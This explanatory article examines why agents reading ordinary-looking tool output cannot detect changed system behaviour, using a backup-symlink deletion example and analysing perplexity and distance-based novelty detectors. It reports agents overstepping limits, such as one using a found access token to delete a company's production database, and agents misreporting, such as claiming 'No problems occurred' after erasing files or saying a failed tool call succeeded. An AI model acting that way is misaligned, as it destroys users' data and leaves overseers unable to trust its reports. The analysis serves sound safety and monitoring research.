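# How Familiar-Looking Text Hides Changed System Behaviour from Language-Model Agents

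## What an agent reads and what it cannot see

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model operates a computer system. It runs shell commands, edits files, clicks through web pages or sends requests to an API (an interface through which one program calls another). People let these agents work on personal machines and company servers, often with permission to change and delete things. The model interacts with these systems only through text, by writing commands and reading the text that comes back.

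The text an agent reads can look ordinary while the system behind it responds to commands in an unusual way. For example, a directory listing can look the same as it would on any other machine, and a routine clean-up command can then destroy files that nobody meant to delete. Agents tend to go ahead as if they knew the consequences. The usual methods for detecting unfamiliar situations help little here, because most of them measure how unusual the text is, and the text is ordinary.

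### The agent loop

Commercial agents share a basic design. Anthropic's *agent loop* describes a version in which the model receives the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model processes the whole prompt again. The prompt therefore grows with every step. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and may fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle at once.

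*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of research agents, treats tools as part of the environment, and the agent gets no information beyond the tool descriptions and the text the tools return. If a tool changes something without reporting it, the agent has no other way to find out.

Researchers usually write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the system is in a hidden state $s_t$, which comprises all the facts that determine what an action does, whether or not any text shows them. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, the text that comes back. Its history is everything it has read and done up to the moment of choice, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Two rules then drive the loop:

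$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on the history. The system's dynamics $P$ turn the current state and the action into a new state and a new observation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces this joint form. When the step number does not matter, we can write that action $a$ moves the system from $s$ to $s'$ and emits text $o$.

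The first rule contains the history and the second contains the state, and the two can differ enormously in size. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent updating a customer record in a company's digital workspace. The observation is the updated record, a success message or an error. The state is the whole workspace, perhaps millions of documents along with service configurations and logs. An action can also change the state with almost no sign of the change in the text. In an example from Long and colleagues, deleting `report.txt` may print nothing informative, and an error appears only on a later attempt to read the file.

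### A copy or a link

On two machines, A and B, an agent works in a directory with two entries, `data` and `backup`. The `data` directory holds the live files of a business, `customers.csv` and `orders.csv`. On machine A, `backup` is a separate copy of `data`. On machine B, `backup` is a symbolic link, a special file that contains only the path of another file or directory, in this case `data`. The user has asked the agent to free some disk space, and an old backup looks like a good first thing to delete.

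| Command | Text on A | Text on B | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | `backup data` | `backup data` | none | none |
| `ls backup` | `customers.csv orders.csv` | `customers.csv orders.csv` | none | none |
| `rm -rf backup/*` | nothing | nothing | deletes the copies | deletes the live files |

Plain `ls` prints a link's name like that of any other entry. Interactive terminals often show links in a different colour, but the colour normally disappears when a program captures the output. Under POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems broadly follow, `ls backup` lists the contents of the directory behind the link unless the user adds `-d`, `-F` or `-l` (POSIX Programmer's Manual, *ls(1p)*). On B those are the live files, whose names match the copies on A.

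The shell first replaces `backup/*` with the matching paths, `backup/customers.csv` and `backup/orders.csv`, and `rm` then removes each of them. According to the Linux manual's *symlink(7)*, nearly every system call follows links in the part of a path before the final slash, so on B both paths lead into `data`. According to the same page, `rm` never follows a link named as its argument, so `rm -rf backup` would have removed only the link on B and left the live files alone. Someone who correctly remembers that `rm` does not follow links can therefore still delete the live files by using `backup/*`.

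The command also prints nothing when it succeeds. `rm` does not use standard output, according to *rm(1p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, and the `-f` option suppresses confirmation prompts. Both machines return the exit status for success. If the agent then runs `ls backup` to check, it gets an empty listing on both. Listing `data` would show a difference, but by then the files on B are already gone.

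The two histories are identical, character for character, until the deletion, so no calculation on that text alone can distinguish the machines. A different command could, since `ls -l` shows the link. A and B run the same rules and differ in one fact about the hidden state. For the agent, this is equivalent to a difference in dynamics, because the same command after the same text has a different consequence.

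Web pages can have this structure too. Suppose two hosting sites have identical "Delete" buttons for a storage volume, and clicking either one removes the volume from the page. One site schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and lets the customer undo it until then. The other erases the data immediately.

With APIs, the ambiguity is part of the standard. *DELETE*, a section of the specification for HTTP, the web's protocol (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), compares the DELETE request to `rm` but adds that the underlying data "might or might not be destroyed" by the server. The server can reply with status code 204, which reports success and means that the server has no further information to send (MDN, *DELETE request method*). It can send this reply whether it has archived the record or erased it.

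In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, according to Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's web dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API carried it out immediately. Railway has since changed the API to match the dashboard, so the same request now has a different effect. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and were deleted with it, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported. But Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the interface, that Railway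 also keeps copies offsite, and that it had recovered the data.

It is hard to know how much of this came from a wrong assumption about the system. The token gave far more access than the task needed, and nobody had asked for a deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying", as reproduced in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. The reply is consistent with a wrong assumption, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model that has to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account of it.

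A smaller case is closer to the copy-or-link example. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A command containing `$HOME` can delete different files depending on the variable's value, which does not appear in the command.

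### Familiar text and novelty scores

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The trained model can assign a probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to each token of any text, given the tokens before it. Surface familiarity is a text's resemblance to what the model saw often in pretraining. Manuals, tutorials and records of shell sessions are common in pretraining data, so a two-word directory listing is among the most familiar kinds of text.

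Perplexity sums up the token probabilities of a text of $N$ tokens in one number:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a coin toss, and a perplexity of 100 means it was as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely tokens. Familiar text tends to have low perplexity.

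Novelty detection is meant to flag inputs unlike a model's training data. A detector computes a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can be based on perplexity or on an estimate of density, meaning how much training data lies near the new input. The detector's input is text or a numerical representation of text, so the listing `backup data` gets the same low score on machine A and machine B. One can also compute perplexity on the agent's own output as a measure of its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, describes that measure as "blind to tool feedback".

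*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls an environment novel when it breaks an assumption that an otherwise successful strategy relied on, rather than when its text is unusual. Often the task doesn't state these assumptions, and they come from what the model has learned about how similar systems usually behave. The changes studied in the paper can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, or how the environment responds (its "dynamics"). Whether a change counts as novel in this sense depends on the task. An agent that only reads files from `backup` can ignore the link on machine B. The paper's own example, a working directory that has become read-only, is easier to notice than the link because the first attempt to write there would normally produce an error message.

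### Ignorance and chance

If unusual text is the wrong thing to look for, one might measure the model's uncertainty directly. Statisticians separate uncertainty from chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty from ignorance (epistemic). No further information improves on a 50% forecast for the toss of a fair coin, the example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), so that uncertainty is chance. Ignorance shrinks as the forecaster learns more. Lin and colleagues set out the standard formula, in which $y$ is the thing to predict, $x$ the input and $\theta$ the model's parameters, themselves uncertain after training:

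$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

Total uncertainty, measured as entropy $H$, is the average uncertainty within plausible models plus the disagreement between them. The disagreement term $I$ represents ignorance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes it as the degree to which training data informs a prediction, so it is closely tied to familiarity.

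In the example of the two machines, suppose that several models, trained on different samples of text, all give a probability of 98% that `backup` is a copy and 2% that it is a link. Because they agree, the ignorance term is zero. The chance term is about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. The same models can all predict with full confidence that `rm -rf backup/*` will print nothing, and be right on both machines. In practice the calculation is cruder still, because a deployed system is usually a single model. With one set of parameters there is no disagreement to measure, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the formula counts everything the model does not know as chance.

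It is also unclear what kind of uncertainty the 2% is. It looks like chance because more pretraining would never reveal whether this particular `backup` is a link, but it also looks like ignorance because one more command would settle the question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) relays the same difficulty for chatbots that can ask the user a question, where the uncertainty can be modelled either as irreducible at that moment or as reducible by asking. Lin and colleagues put uncertainty from tools and environments in its own category and argue that no amount of introspection on the model can estimate it.

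### Why caution needs a signal

An agent that double-checks every step gets little done, but it will eventually destroy something if it never checks. Lin and colleagues propose using uncertainty to decide when to trust the system and when it should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. A simple rule is to check first whenever $qL > c$, where $q$ is the probability that the action does serious harm, $L$ is the size of the loss and $c$ is the effort of checking.

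The agent has to estimate $q$ from its history, which is the same on A and B. If 2% of such directories are links, then 2% is the correct estimate on both machines. For this command, that risk seems high enough to justify a check on both machines without any signal, because if the live files represent a week's work, the expected loss is most of an hour and the check takes a second. But an agent cannot check every fact that could change what a command does before each step. A signal of ignorance is supposed to pick out the few that deserve a check, and when the agent chooses `rm -rf backup/*`, nothing in the text on machine B singles out the link.

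Public accident reports suggest that agents are often in this position. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing files and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to the filesystem. For example, a routine build command can run a malicious script hidden in a component the project depends on. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded its reaction. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The collection includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how often accidents happen. The 68% also combines agents that overlooked a warning with agents that never had one.

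## Which changes can be found from the text alone

Anyone who builds a detector must first decide which changes it should find. Suppose a company moves its servers to a new operating system. All the prompts and error messages now read differently, but every command does what it did before. Later the company saves space by replacing the copies in its `backup` directories with links. The prompts stay the same, but a familiar clean-up command now destroys live files. A detector that reads text will easily detect the harmless change of operating system but may be unable to detect the links.

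### Input shift and outcome shift

Researchers who study data streams have standard terms for this difference. Let $X$ be what a model can see before it makes a prediction, and $Y$ the outcome it has to predict. The probability of seeing both together splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

Input shift is a change in $P(X)$, which makes some inputs more common and others rarer. Outcome shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same input leads to different outcomes than before. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of drift detection, calls these virtual drift and real drift. It also notes that $X$ depends on time under input shift, while under outcome shift $Y$ depends on time even when $X$ is known. Both can happen at once, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025)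 calls mixture drift.

For an agent, $X$ is the whole history before an action and $Y$ is what the action does, including effects that no text ever reports. The hidden state $s$ connects the two. For a fixed action $a$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid s, a)$$

Here $P(s \mid x)$ is the share of systems in state $s$ among those that produce the history $x$, and $P(y \mid s, a)$ describes what action $a$ does in that state. An outcome shift can come from a change in either factor. If links replace copies but the listing stays the same, $P(s \mid x)$ changes while `rm` works as before. Railway's change to its API after the PocketOS deletion altered $P(y \mid s, a)$ instead.

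| Change | Example | What a test of the history can find |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift only | A new operating system words its messages differently, and commands work as before | The new wording |
| Outcome shift only | Links replace copies in `backup`, and every listing looks the same | Nothing |
| Both | An update changes the version banner and the way deletion works | The banner |

In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) apply a similar definition to agents that store past experience. A stored experience goes out of date when the same action in the same situation no longer has the same distribution of outcomes. They call this outcome shift explicit drift when the visible result changes, for example after an interface update. They call it implicit drift when the visible result may look much the same and only a later consequence changes, such as a score or a user's reaction.

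One test in *EvoBelief* (2026) shows an outcome shift using a locked door and three keys. The blue key opens the door in episodes 1 to 20 and the green key in episodes 21 to 40, without any notice to the agent of the switch. The red key matches the door's colour but never opens it. When episode 21 begins, the agent's history is the same as it would have been without a switch. Once the agent tries the blue key and fails, that failure becomes part of its history, so an outcome shift at one step can become an input shift at the next. An agent can detect such a shift by comparing results with predictions, but only after it has acted, which is too late if the action was a deletion.

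### The limit on any test of the history

Suppose a detector reads only the history, and we want to know how well it could do. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of histories on ordinary systems and $P_1$ the distribution on changed ones. For each history $x$, the detector raises an alarm with probability $\varphi(x)$. This covers both a novelty score with a threshold, where $\varphi(x)$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and a second language model that reads the history and gives a verdict.

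The detection rate $D$ is the share of changed systems that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of ordinary systems that do:

$$D = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,P_1(x), \qquad F = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,P_0(x)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D - F = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,\big[P_1(x) - P_0(x)\big]$$

Histories that are rarer on changed systems add negative terms to this sum, so the best possible detector never raises an alarm for them. Histories that are more common on changed systems add positive terms, so the best detector always raises one. No detector can do better than that:

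$$D - F \;\le \sum_{x:\,P_1(x) > P_0(x)} \big[P_1(x) - P_0(x)\big] = \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The sum on the right is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no history can occur under both. Equivalently, it is the most that the probability of any set of histories can differ between the two distributions.

If histories have the same distribution on changed and ordinary systems, the distance is 0 and $D = F$ for every detector at every threshold. A detector that catches 5% of changed systems then also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary ones, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

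Now suppose 3% of changed systems display a new version banner and the rest look the same as ordinary systems. The distance is 0.03, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary systems catches at most 8% of changed ones. If one system in 100 has changed, then among 10,000 systems the detector catches at most 8 of the 100 changed ones and raises about 495 false alarms.

Researchers often report a detector's quality as AUROC, the probability that a random changed case gets a higher score than a random unchanged one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With a distance of 0.03, AUROC can be at most about 0.53 under the limit above.

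*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves the same limit in another form and extends it to monitors that watch a sequence of inputs over time. The proof combines Le Cam's lemma, which links the error of the best test between two distributions to their total variation distance, with the data-processing inequality, under which no calculation on the data can make two distributions easier to tell apart. A test that uses a perplexity, a numerical representation or a summary of the history can therefore do no better than the best test that uses the full text.

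More data can raise the ceiling, because the relevant distance for a batch of histories is between the distributions of whole batches. In the banner example, suppose an operator compares 100 changed servers with 100 ordinary ones, and each changed server has an independent 3% chance of showing the banner. The chance that at least one changed server shows it is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. But an agent about to run one command on one server has only one history. And a larger batch doesn't help if whole batches have the same distribution before and after the change.

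A given detector can also fall far below this limit. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes in which the averages of both the inputs and the outcomes move, but the distribution of the monitored score stays exactly the same. Small changes are hard to find even with a good score. Hinder and colleagues point out that 100 samples may be enough for one data stream while 10,000 are too few for another, so they focus on controlling false alarms and accept that a detector will miss mild shifts.

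### What detectors missed in experiments

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. In some streams only the inputs changed, and in others only the rule connecting inputs to labels. One detector, D3, uses only the inputs. It trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. D3 found the input change within 1,000 samples and gave no false alarms, but it missed every change that affected only the rule.

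Such a miss can make a model much less accurate. On one type of stream, a model that was never retrained had an accuracy of 60%, compared with 86% for a model retrained after each alarm from Oda's own detector. That detector also reads the labels, and it missed no outcome changes. When the labels arrived 1,000 samples late, its alarms for outcome changes came 1,000 samples later.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They kept the inputs the same and swapped the labels, which lowered the model's accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. Their monitor uses only the new inputs and the model's predictions for them. On nine of the ten datasets, the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the swap.

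The exception was the Covertype dataset, where the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. When the researchers drew the test examples, they slightly altered the mix of inputs as a side effect, and the monitor responded to that. They also ran the reverse test, changing how common each class was while keeping the examples within each class typical. Accuracy hardly changed, but the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 or more on seven of the ten datasets.

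In an illustrative image test, Sanderink used a secondary model to estimate how badly an image classifier would do on each picture, then averaged the estimates over batches of 10,000 pictures. When the batches contained blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, the average estimate identified high-error batches with an AUROC of 0.955. Sanderink then took a single set of 10,000 pictures and shuffled the meaning of the labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's error varied enormously, but the average estimate stayed the same and AUROC fell to 0.500.

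The scores of seven other methods that use no labels, including disagreement between two models, fell from at least 0.998 to 0.500. Because the pictures never changed, these results were, in Sanderink's words, "mechanically guaranteed". They illustrate the limit but add no independent evidence for it.

### When clues help

These experiments deliberately hold the inputs fixed, but in real systems the inputs seldom stay the same when the system changes. A changed system may show a new version number, a date after an announced changeover, an unusual path or an odd result from an earlier command. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that read only inputs rely on the assumption that inputs and outcomes often change together. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which such detectors found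 outcome changes only when the inputs had also changed.

The clue can be ordinary text. `backup` is a copy of `data` on machine A and a link to it on machine B. Suppose the agent first measures disk use, as it well might when the user wants more space. On both machines, `du -sh data` reports 20 GB. For the whole directory, `du -sh .` reports 40 GB on A, where the files exist twice, and 20 GB on B, because `du` doesn't follow the link. Neither number on B is unusual, so a score for unusual text is unlikely to flag them. But an agent that compares them can work out that `backup` takes up almost no space of its own, which is good reason to look more closely before deleting anything.

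A clue can help only if it appears in the history before the action. In this example, that depends on whether the agent ran `du`. The clue also has to be more common on changed systems than on ordinary ones. A version banner that differs from server to server for unrelated reasons adds nothing to the total variation distance. The detector also needs a way to interpret the clue. A timestamp of 3 June is informative only to someone who knows that the provider changed its deletion rules on 1 June.

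Some clues are accidents of data collection. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks language models whether a transcript comes from a safety test or from real use. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the answers. A detector for changed systems could go wrong in the same way if its developers build all their changed test machines from one disk image. It may learn to recognise a hostname, then fail on changed machines elsewhere. The side effect in Covertype was an accident of this kind, and without that explanation, an AUROC of 0.79 would have looked like partial success at finding outcome changes.

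Relying on clues also causes false alarms over harmless differences. Nguyen and colleagues included seven datasets whose inputs shifted without hurting accuracy. With fixed settings, their monitor correctly raised no alarm on these only half the time on average. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence raised this to 83%, but they warn that an overconfident model would then suppress real alarms. That is a serious drawback for agents, which may be most confident when the text looks familiar.

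At the other extreme, the new text may have almost nothing in common with earlier text, a case Oda labels "incomparable". There are hardly any earlier outcomes for the same inputs, so the data can't show whether the rule that produces the outcomes has changed. An alarm on a completely unfamiliar system is a reason to collect information about it, but it doesn't show whether the system's commands behave unusually.

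### What a larger model can add

Larger models seem better at using clues. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compares contexts that resemble normal use with contexts that contain implicit signs of a test. Across four model families, the models' ability to distinguish the two internally grew with model size along a power law. Recognising a changed computer system is a different task, but it also depends on small differences in text. A larger model may also have been trained on the release notes that explain what a version number implies, or be more likely to detect that two disk-usage figures are inconsistent.

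All of this brings a detector closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it. A model of any size bases its verdict only on the history, because its weights are the same whichever machine it is working on. Knowing more about how people set up backups can help it estimate more accurately how often `backup` is a link, but not determine whether it is on A or B.

However, a more capable agent can run a different command. The distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$ depend on the agent's actions as well as the systems, because its commands determine which text comes back. If an agent always runs `ls -l` before deleting, its histories on A and B differ every time, and the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$ goes from 0 to 1.

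## Scoring text for novelty with likelihood, perplexity and distance

When a changed system leaves a clue in the text, a detector still has to find it. The simplest detectors compare new text with text from normal operation and flag whatever is unusual, without needing labels or a list of known problems. Some use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens. Others turn the text into a vector and measure its distance from the vectors of earlier texts.

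### How to compute the scores

To build a likelihood score for an agent, an operator first collects reference transcripts, which are records of sessions on systems that behaved normally. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run a language model over the new transcript and record the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Average the negative log-probabilities. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and its exponential is the perplexity.
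3. Compute the same average for reference transcripts that the model did not see in training, and set a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%.
4. Flag any new transcript above the threshold.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models, drops missing or infinite values before averaging and returns $10^{10}$ when the average exceeds 50 nats, to avoid numerical overflow. It scores the model's own responses, whereas an operator looking for changes in the system would score the text that the tools return.

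This version needs no training, but the language model can also be fitted to the reference data first. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned a model on safe conversations, so that high perplexity meant that text differed from those conversations rather than from web text in general. They set the threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate could be too high for an agent if the operator scores every step separately. Over 200 tool calls with independent errors, it gives an average of two false alarms and an 87% chance of at least one.

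Distance scores use embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents tokens internally. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in a text to get a single vector $z$. They then fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the vectors of the training texts, and scored each new text by its Mahalanobis distance:

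$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts hardly vary. The formula gives the negative log-density of the fitted normal distribution, apart from a constant and a factor of one half, so this distance is also a density score. A common alternative is the distance to the nearest reference vectors. The operator sets the threshold in the same way as for perplexity.

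### Unfamiliar formats, languages and domains

These scores can work very well when the text itself is unlike the training text. Ren and colleagues tested a news summariser trained on BBC articles. The Mahalanobis distance of the input separated BBC articles from Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues with an AUROC of at least 0.974. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on short film reviews. Its perplexity then separated film reviews from reviews of businesses with an AUROC of 0.987.

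Feng and colleagues machine-translated ordinary, harmless conversations into Swahili. A guard model (a classifier that recognises unsafe conversations) flagged none of them, but combining it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%, and combining it with perplexity flagged 10.9%. Feng and colleagues count these as false alarms, but they are correct detections for someone who wants to know whether an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. After the researchers added just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data, the distance-based combination flagged only 7.6%.

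Novelty scores also helped Feng and colleagues detect kinds of misbehaviour that the guard model had not been trained on. Across seven test sets of such misbehaviour, adding both perplexity and distance raised the average detection rate from about 31% to 39%. The best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model 20 times larger.

For an agent, a log in an unknown format, a terminal set to another language or the API of a specialised industry might raise such an alarm, but the alarm need not mean that anything is wrong. In the film-review experiment, a separate classifier trained to tell positive from negative reviews was correct on 93.8% of the film reviews and 94.4% of the business reviews. The change that perplexity detected so well therefore did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

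### Odd behaviour in ordinary words

A likelihood score measures how common the wording is, and systems mostly report unusual behaviour in common wording. `Permission denied` and `No such file or directory` appear in many manuals and forum posts, partly because people paste error messages when they ask for help. If a server starts refusing changes it used to accept, its replies will be among the most familiar text an agent reads.

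Empty output is even harder to score. When `rm` deletes the live files on machine B, it prints nothing, and an average over zero tokens is undefined. The detector can score only the surrounding text, such as a note from the harness that the command has finished, and that note is the same after every successful deletion.

Experiments on ordinary prose show that perplexity can respond very little when the meaning changes but the vocabulary doesn't. Arora and colleagues used film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the verdict, for example from praise to criticism. Perplexity distinguished the edited reviews from the originals with an AUROC of 0.535, hardly better than chance. A simple classifier trained on word counts from both groups reached 0.775, so the words contained some evidence that perplexity missed.

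Novelty scores can miss a change of subject when the new text shares many words with the training data. Ren and colleagues also tested an English-to-French translation model, using legal texts as the out-of-domain material. All the methods they tried, including perplexity and several embedding scores, had an AUROC between 0.355 and 0.511. The legal texts shared 48.8% of their single words with the training data, more than any other test set did, and the researchers suggest that this overlap contributed to the failure.

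The opposite error also occurs, because harmless text can be hard to predict. No model can predict a random hexadecimal digit with a probability above 1 in 16, so each digit has an average surprisal of at least about 2.8 nats. A routine build log full of random identifiers can score higher for novelty than a plain English sentence such as "The backups are gone."

### One surprising token among hundreds

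Suppose the text does contain a clue, and the language model finds it surprising. A transcript has 400 tokens, of which 399 cost 0.6 nats each and one costs 9 nats, a probability of about 1 in 8,100. The average is

$$\frac{399 \times 0.6 + 9}{400} = \frac{248.4}{400} \approx 0.62$$

Without the surprising token, the transcript's average would be 0.60 nats per token. If the averages of reference transcripts are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.72, and the transcript would need six such tokens to reach it. Each token's effect shrinks as an agent's history grows. In a history of 40,000 tokens, a single 9-nat token raises the average by about 0.0002.

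Scoring each observation separately may still miss the surprising token. In a 20-token message, the same token raises the average from 0.60 to 1.02, but the averages of short texts also vary more. If tokens vary independently, the standard deviation grows to about 0.22 and the threshold to about 1.12, so the message doesn't set off an alarm.

Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in practice. Perplexity worked well on excessively flattering replies, in which many tokens were unusual. It did badly on conversations in which an assistant lied about its tools, for instance by saying that a function call had succeeded when it had returned an error. Only a few tokens in these conversations were anomalous. The guard model alone caught 0.6% of these conversations. Adding perplexity reduced that to 0.1%, less than the 1% of ordinary conversations that the combination flagged by mistake.

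*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that average log-probability can hide an error. The proof covers Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, with common ways of encoding token positions. The model has to copy strings of 0s and 1s and always outputs the digit it finds most likely. If it copies every beginning of some infinite string correctly and with complete certainty, there must be other, ever longer strings that it copies wrongly, even though the average negative log-probability of the right answer approaches zero as these strings get longer.

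The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B, comparing strings of zeros with strings of zeros that end in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the model's chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, even though the perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the line. According to Veličković and colleagues, the proof depends mainly on averaging and hardly at all on the formula for perplexity.

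Averaging embeddings loses information in a similar way. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens and each token's embedding has two numbers. Every familiar text has one token near $(1, 1)$ and one near $(-1, -1)$, while every foreign text has one near $(-1, 1)$ and one near $(1, -1)$. No foreign token is near a familiar one, but every text's average is close to $(0, 0)$, so the distance between averages cannot separate the two groups.

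### Why low density is a poor sign of novelty

Density can mislead even about input shift, which it is supposed to detect. The best-known evidence comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, the opposite of what one would expect. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image.

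Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other types of model and with several other pairs of datasets. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, they traced the effect to the variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) offered a more intuitive explanation: the background dominates the likelihood. For a model trained on pictures of clothes, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits have more black around them than clothes do, so the model gave them higher likelihoods than the clothes it was trained on.

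Repetition in text can have the same effect as an empty background, making unusual input look familiar. When Arora and colleagues added the phrase "and true is true" five times to ordinary sentence pairs, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 for detecting the altered pairs, which looked much more familiar than the normal ones. An agent could produce this effect by retrying a failing command, because each repeat of the same error message is easier to predict than the one before.

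Their main comparison covered 14 pairs of familiar and foreign datasets. In 12 of them, the foreign texts differed mainly in background, such as genre or style, and perplexity did better than a classifier's confidence on 11 of these. In the other two, the foreign texts belonged to categories the classifier had never seen, such as new sections of a news site. Perplexity scored only 0.602 and 0.754 on these two pairs, while the classifier's confidence scored 0.789 and 0.888. A new category is still an input shift, since the articles themselves are different, but perplexity is less sensitive to it than to a new style.

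Perplexity can do worse than chance on realistic text with no artificial repetition. Ren and colleagues (2022) measured the perplexity of summaries written by their BBC-trained model. The AUROC for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 0.424, so the summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than the summaries of BBC articles. Part of the reason may be that the model often failed by writing stock phrases, such as "All images are copyrighted", which are easy to predict. Hofmann and colleagues later obtained almost the same AUROC, 0.417, with the same kind of model.

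For translation, the two groups got very different results. Both trained a Transformer of the same standard size on the same English–French collection and used texts about computing as foreign material. The AUROC of perplexity was 0.343 in the 2022 paper and 0.913 in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment. One model trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and it isn't clear which difference matters. An operator should measure the score on their own transcripts before relying on a published figure.

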